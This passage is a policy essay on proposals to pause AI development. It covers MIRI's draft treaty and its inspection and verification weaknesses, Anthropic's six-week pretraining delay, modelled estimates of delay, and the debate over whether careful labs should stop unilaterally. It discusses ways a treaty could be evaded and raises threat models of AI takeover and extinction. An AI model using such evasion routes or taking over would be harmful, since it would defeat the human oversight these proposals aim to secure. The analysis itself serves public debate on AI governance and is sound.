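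Surprise inspections look weaker. A member could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the whole Executive Council agreed, so the United States could veto an inspection in Nevada and China could veto one in Xinjiang. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. In the draft on the book's website, a simple majority could approve one. Requiring unanimity may make the agreement more acceptable to the United States and China, but it protects the two countries most able to cheat. Scher and colleagues expect each to rely on its own spies as well.

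More efficient training methods are a harder problem than hidden chips. Scher and colleagues assume that without research limits, the compute needed for a given ability would fall threefold each year. After just over four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²², and anyone could train it without telling the technical body. At Epoch AI's more recent estimate of tenfold a year, the same drop would take two years.

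The research limits are meant to prevent this, but they are the part governments would find hardest to check. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might develop an entirely different kind of AI. They expect the law and social disapproval to deter most researchers. Punishing the publication of new methods would slow their spread, but it would not remove the methods that are already public.

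Existing models might do some of the forbidden research. The draft lets them keep running because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. Scher and colleagues warn that if models became good at it, inspectors would have to monitor what running models were doing as well as check for new training, which would be more invasive and perhaps impossible. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so this assumption is probably now the most outdated in the draft.

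Critics also worry about the power such an agreement would give governments. Officials would track chips, inspect private companies and monitor where researchers worked, and Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. But this could happen only if somebody succeeded in aligning it, which they consider unlikely, so their case for accepting these powers depends much more on the risk of extinction than on the risk of a corporate dictatorship.

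Under the draft, the technical body has no army, and the United States and China can each veto what it does, so it is not the global organisation with unchecked power that Dean Ball feared. Other countries have much less protection, because they get no vote on the thresholds or on amendments unless the United States and China invite them onto the council. A French laboratory would need permission from both countries to train a model with a hundredth of GPT-4's compute.

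Scher and colleagues concede that there was no political will for any of this in 2025. They outline preliminary steps, starting with hotlines between the American and Chinese governments and a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. The two countries would then notify each other of large training runs and test ways of inspecting chips before agreeing to the ban. These early steps would be useful even if the treaty never followed. But they would take time, and Scher and colleagues warn that chips would meanwhile spread and training would get cheaper.

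## Short company pauses and the 2026 dispute over stopping alone

MIRI's draft treaty would begin with a hotline between the American and Chinese governments, and the White House has since taken steps to set one up for reporting AI incidents. Neither country has agreed to halt any training. In November 2026, one company voluntarily postponed a training run, while people worried about AI argued over whether anyone should stop before their rivals do.

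### Six weeks at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest part of a training run. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic's other research continues.

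In September, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes laws to slow the pace and lists what Anthropic is doing voluntarily. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. It mainly wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from being copied by a thief. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

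The headline on that post uses "paused", but Amodei wrote "delayed". In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But a halt to one training run that is due to end in January is still the kind of pause the 2023 letter asked for, though much smaller.

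| | Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Anthropic's delay, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | All AI labs | One company |
| Length | At least six months | At least six weeks |
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model |
| What the time is for | Shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders | Better alignment and better protection of the weights |
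| Who decides when it ends | Nobody named | Anthropic |

Anthropic's minimum of six weeks is less than a quarter of the letter's six months. Both texts also set a standard to reach, but only Anthropic's has a judge for that standard, which is Anthropic itself. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause. Anthropic told the public only after its delay had begun, though it has started to work with outside evaluators who have roughly the access of employees and could presumably tell whether a large training run was under way.

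Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies from each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. Those gaps are a fair measure of how far the delay might set Anthropic back against its competitors, but they don't measure how much time it gives everyone else.

### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, tried to answer it. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days in the group's model, but thought this was a slight underestimate.

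The delay shrinks so much because research and development continue. While the run is on hold, Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep working on training methods and data, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Zvi predicted the same effect for the six-month pause in 2023. The AI Futures Project's figures put Anthropic's net delay at about 5–7% of the original delay. At that rate, six months without pretraining would have produced a net delay of 9 to 13 days, although the rate may well differ for a longer halt, or for 2023, when AI did far less of the research.

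Lifland was more interested in another of Amodei's measures. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment and suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He wants to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next.

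Gould and Bostock (2026) also ran the waiting periods through the AI Futures Project's model, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The first two columns of results below are Lifland's medians, which are very uncertain, and the last is from Gould and Bostock. All the results assume that the wait applies to each successive model.

| Wait for each new model | AI does all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
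|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months later (60–90 days) | 126 days later |

Because a 14-day wait is repeated with every model, it delays superintelligence much more than a single six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities. The effect is still smaller than one might expect because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

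Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the two results are extended in a straight line, delaying superintelligence by one year would take a wait of about six months for every new model. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, but it suggests that his 60 to 90 days would fall well short of his target.

Besides postponing the run, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, as one commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out. If those researchers do good work, the six weeks could be worth more than the estimated 2–3 days, because the model estimates only how long danger is postponed, not how much safer the next system will be.

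The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September essay to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50, when the only sensible thing is to stop the car. After reading the sequel, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. The comparison is a good criticism of the 14-day wait, but it leaves out the other companies. Everyone is exposed to the risks that each company takes, so people may be no safer if one company stops and the others continue.

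### The case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander had made roughly that argument a few weeks earlier in a LessWrong post called *Against SURA* (his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander says supporters of SURA think companies worried about alignment must stop even if the race will go on without them, worried employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects others to continue.

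Alexander would prefer a worldwide halt, which he calls Plan A. His Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a dialogue in which a supporter proposes that the United States and China pause together, and an opponent keeps complaining that China would race ahead while America stood still. Alexander plainly sympathizes with the exasperated supporter, but he disagrees with people who would stop whether or not anyone joins them.

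From Zvi's summary and Alexander's later comments, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A worldwide halt would be best, and people should work for it.
2. It probably will not happen. Many of the futures in which humanity survives are therefore ones where somebody builds superintelligence without a worldwide halt, which Alexander calls Plan C.
3. In those futures, survival depends heavily on how seriously the leading companies take alignment.
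4. If the most careful companies stop, or their most careful employees leave, less careful people will lead the race.
5. Stopping alone therefore sacrifices much of the hope in Plan C for a better chance at Plan A, and Alexander doubts that it even improves that chance.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) adds an economic reason for the fourth step. Monitoring a training run properly, or delaying it when something looks wrong, takes time and money, so a company can do this only if it is ahead. Decker argues that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

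Plan C includes its own pause. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) says that the careful companies first widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before a careless rival catches up. This is very close to the "surgical pause" that Alexander described in 2023, with companies in place of countries.

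The weakness of such a pause is that it can last no longer than the lead, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and he does not believe anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. If he is right, Plan C is mostly a way to gamble more carefully. Alexander's point is that this could still be worthwhile when nothing better is available.

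### What a lone stop has to achieve

Alexander's trade-off can be written down. Let *g* be the chance of a worldwide halt, *s* the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and *c* the chance that it survives if there isn't. The overall chance of survival is

*g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × *c*

Suppose that careful companies stopping alone would raise the chance of a worldwide halt by *x*, but lower the chance of surviving without one by *y*. Then stopping alone helps if

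*x* × (*s* − *c*) > (1 − *g* − *x*) × *y*

The next table uses invented numbers because nobody knows the real ones. The chance of a worldwide halt starts at 10%, and a halt would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. If the careful companies drop out and the halt never comes, humanity loses a tenth of the chance of survival it had.

| Chance of surviving without a worldwide halt | The same chance if careful companies have stopped | Chance of a halt needed to make up for it |
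|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 50%, up from 10% |
| 50% | 45% | 20%, up from 10% |
| 10% | 9% | About 11%, up from 10% |

Someone who gives careful companies a four-in-five chance of success should want them to carry on unless stopping would transform world politics, while someone who gives them a one-in-ten chance should want them to stop if that would help politics even slightly. MIRI's leaders are in the last row or below it, because they put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Much of the dispute over tactics is therefore the old disagreement about how hard alignment is.

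The table also assumes that stopping alone makes a worldwide halt more likely and hurts Plan C, but both assumptions are disputed. If Alexander is right that SURA makes even a worldwide halt less likely, *x* is negative and the last column never applies.

Zvi questions the other assumption. He agrees that a large share of the hope lies in Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he thinks most of the actions in question help both plans by different amounts. An extreme version of SURA, in which every careful person left at once, could well damage Plan C. He is unsure, but he expects reasonable steps, such as a few resignations or one company's halt, to help on balance. If so, *y* in the formula would also be negative, and there would be no trade-off.

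His examples are reasonable. When people leave a lab and publicly explain why, the public and politicians learn something, and a lab that keeps losing staff this way has a reason to be more careful. He also argues that companies that advance AI capabilities use up time that everyone needs. A careful company's lead is less valuable if its own work brought the danger closer.

Zvi also makes a simpler moral argument, that a person helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He says he isn't a deontologist, meaning someone who judges acts by rules rather than results, but that building such a thing seems wrong by deontological standards. Alexander can answer that a person who leaves and is replaced by someone careless has avoided personal guilt without making anyone safer. Whether that is true of a particular job depends on who would get it next,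 and neither of them can say much about that in general.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander chose an easy target. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company can stop first without promising to stay stopped. His version goes like this:

1. One leading company announces that it has stopped capability research. This could mean all its frontier training runs, or those and its small-scale work on capabilities as well.
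2. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It offers to adapt the definition later so that others can adopt it.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and to products, instead of dismissing them.
4. If other companies pause as well, the halt continues.
5. If they do not, training resumes.

Because of the last step, Alexander's main objection, that pausing lets careless companies take the lead, does not apply. Suppose the company is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks. If nobody follows, it has lost at most half its lead and is still in front, with more alignment work done than before.

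Alexander might prefer his own second choice, in which the careful companies agree to pause together before any of them stops. This looks safer because nobody gives anything up until everyone has signed. Irving denies that such an agreement is any easier to get. A company that promises to pause if others do has to judge from ambiguous hints whether the others would pause too, and companies tend not to act on evidence like that. They would have much better evidence if a competitor had already stopped.

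Irving's plan has a similar problem, because somebody has to decide when the others have failed to follow. A rival might pause only half its training, or ask for another month to decide. A fixed deadline would help, but rivals would then know exactly how long they had to hold out.

Whether the other companies would join a pause depends on what they want. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In an assurance game, each company would most like everyone to pause and keeps training only because it doubts the others, so one company visibly pausing first may be enough to persuade the rest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would most like to train while the others pause. It loses nothing by ignoring a conditional pause, because the worst that can happen is that the first company resumes training.

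Some evidence supports the first picture. Tegmark said in 2023 that many company leaders privately wanted a pause but could not stop alone. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter that Soares accused of softpedaling, said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asked the American government to help develop international tools for slowing down together, and now has 1,386 signatories. But these are the views of employees and of one campaigner. In 2025, Tegmark invited chief executives to sign a statement that would have bound their competitors too, and none of them signed. The companies may also differ, in which case a conditional pause would bring in some of them and leave the most determined one further ahead.

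Lifland recommends much the same sequence for countries. The United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The possible deals Lifland names are the AI Futures Project's plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, and MIRI's draft treaty. If the talks fail and China seems set on racing regardless, the United States should resume, but as slowly as it can without losing. A critic of SURA could accept nearly all of this, because Alexander defines SURA as requiring a country to stop even when it expects the race to continue.

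Irving says Alexander admits, deep in his post, that he is arguing against a weak version of the idea. That makes the disagreement narrower than the titles suggest. Both would welcome a pause among the careful companies, but they differ on whether one of those companies should pause before the others do.

### Good guys and doomsday devices

Vitalik, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Plan C on different grounds. An admirer of Alexander since his teens, he used Alexander's older essays to argue against him. In one, Alexander praised "asymmetric" weapons, such as honest argument, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, whereas violence works equally well for both.

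Vitalik considers racing to build superintelligence first a symmetric weapon, because anyone who believes they are the good guys can follow Plan C, including a Chinese laboratory that distrusts Anthropic. If everyone reasons this way, they will all race. He concluded that the plan differs greatly in tone from the cruder patriotism of some American technologists but amounts to the same thing in practice.

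Amodei rejects this description of Anthropic. In his November essay he wrote that its "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He said it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He admits that this approach works better if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is then running two races at once and drawing others into both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff if the safety practices at the "top" are still far from adequate.

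Alexander's answer to Vitalik appears in Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He repeated that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to pause, and his second is for the most careful companies to pause together. He does not accept that people should press the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies stay armed, and he thinks war is evil but would not tell Ukrainians to desert.

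Pace offered different comparisons. In one, more than 100 nuclear explosions would kill everyone on Earth. A hostile country is secretly building enough bombs to threaten that, and another country starts building its own to make the threat first. Pace asks whether, if you stopped the hostile country, you would reward the other one or punish it too.

If Ukraine wins its war, it survives, but if Pace's third country succeeds, the world has another arsenal that can end it. Alexander's analogies are better if a superintelligence from a careful company would probably be safe, and Pace's are better if it would be nearly as deadly as anyone else's. The analogies cannot settle the argument, because choosing between them depends on how likely humanity is to survive Plan C, which was the first column of the table.

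Some people in the dispute also disagree about how much time is left. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within at least three years. According to Zvi (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, told an interviewer in November that AI might take over within 6–12 months, and called for a pause with no set end date, to last until alignment and security are in a much better state. If he is right about the timing, Plan C's final pause would have to begin almost at once, and Alexander's position would differ very little from that of the people he criticised.

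### Might a pause never end?

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) thinks that a serious pause now would probably mean superintelligence is never built, whereas everyone so far has assumed that a halt can be lifted. wolajacy considers this outcome worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The post changes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "if no one builds it, everyone dies", which presumably means that people would go on dying of old age and disease.

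According to this argument, AI progress depends on better chips, which come slowly and steadily, and on growing investment, which is fast but relies on momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, investors, who scare easily, would pull their money out, and restarting would be difficult. AI would then enter a "winter" in which progress came only from better chips.

This is a good reason to expect a slow restart, but not a permanent stop. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $625 million in ten years and about $39 million in twenty, so somebody could eventually afford it without a boom. AI research also recovered from earlier winters in the 1970s and around 1990. A pause would be much more likely to become permanent through law and habit. Heninger's finding that governments rarely lift bans completely is better evidence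 for wolajacy's fear than the behaviour of investors is.

The winter argument also conflicts with the older objection about compute overhang. If investors pull out during a halt, the labs cannot afford to use several years of better chips all at once when it ends. A sudden jump therefore becomes less likely as a permanent stop becomes more likely, though a critic can worry about either.

How much the risk of a permanent pause matters depends on how bad a permanent pause would be. On the harshest view, never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. Without the pause, the chance of a good outcome is 80%. With it, the chance is 90% multiplied by the chance that development ever resumes, so the pause is worth it if the chance of a permanent stop is below about 11%. Most people would not regard a world of ordinary human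 lives as equal to extinction, and for them the pause could be worth it even if a permanent stop were much more likely than that.

This worry applies to the shutdown, and to any pause whose exit condition is too strict for anyone to meet. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's delay, which the company can end whenever it likes and has said it expects to end in January, or to Irving's pause, which ends automatically if it fails.

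### Yudkowsky's objection, applied to six weeks

In 2023 Yudkowsky complained that the letter asked for too little and understated the danger. The first complaint applies far more strongly to Anthropic's six-week delay, which is about 1/260 of the 30 years he thought alignment might take. The AI Futures Project estimates that the real delay is only a few days. The delay also covers only one company, whereas Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop everyone.

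The second complaint applies to Amodei's essay more than to the delay. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Yudkowsky denied in TIME that anyone knew how to make the risks small. Amodei's essay also gives a much milder picture of the danger than the 2023 letter, which warned about losing control of civilisation.

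But those complaints were Yudkowsky's reasons for not signing the letter. He refused in 2023 because of what the public would take his signature to mean, and Anthropic did not ask for anyone's signature when it postponed its own training run. He had thought the letter's pause better than none, and he could consistently call a six-week delay slightly better than none while rejecting everything Amodei wrote around it.

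His worry about false reassurance does apply here. People who read that Anthropic has "paused" may conclude that the industry is dealing with the problem and see less need for a law. But Zvi argued in 2023 that a small halt is useful practice for a larger one, and Lifland now says the same of the 14-day wait. Anthropic's delay is also a small counterexample to the claim that no company can hold back alone, but only if Anthropic does not resume early because a rival has released something better.

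The delay may be worth more than it looks. If, as assumed earlier, alignment is equally likely to take any length of time up to 30 years and too little time means extinction, two or three extra days would save about 1.5 to 2 million lives on average. That holds only if the pause delays dangerous capabilities worldwide. If OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory would have reached them first anyway, Anthropic's six-week pause would delay only its own work.
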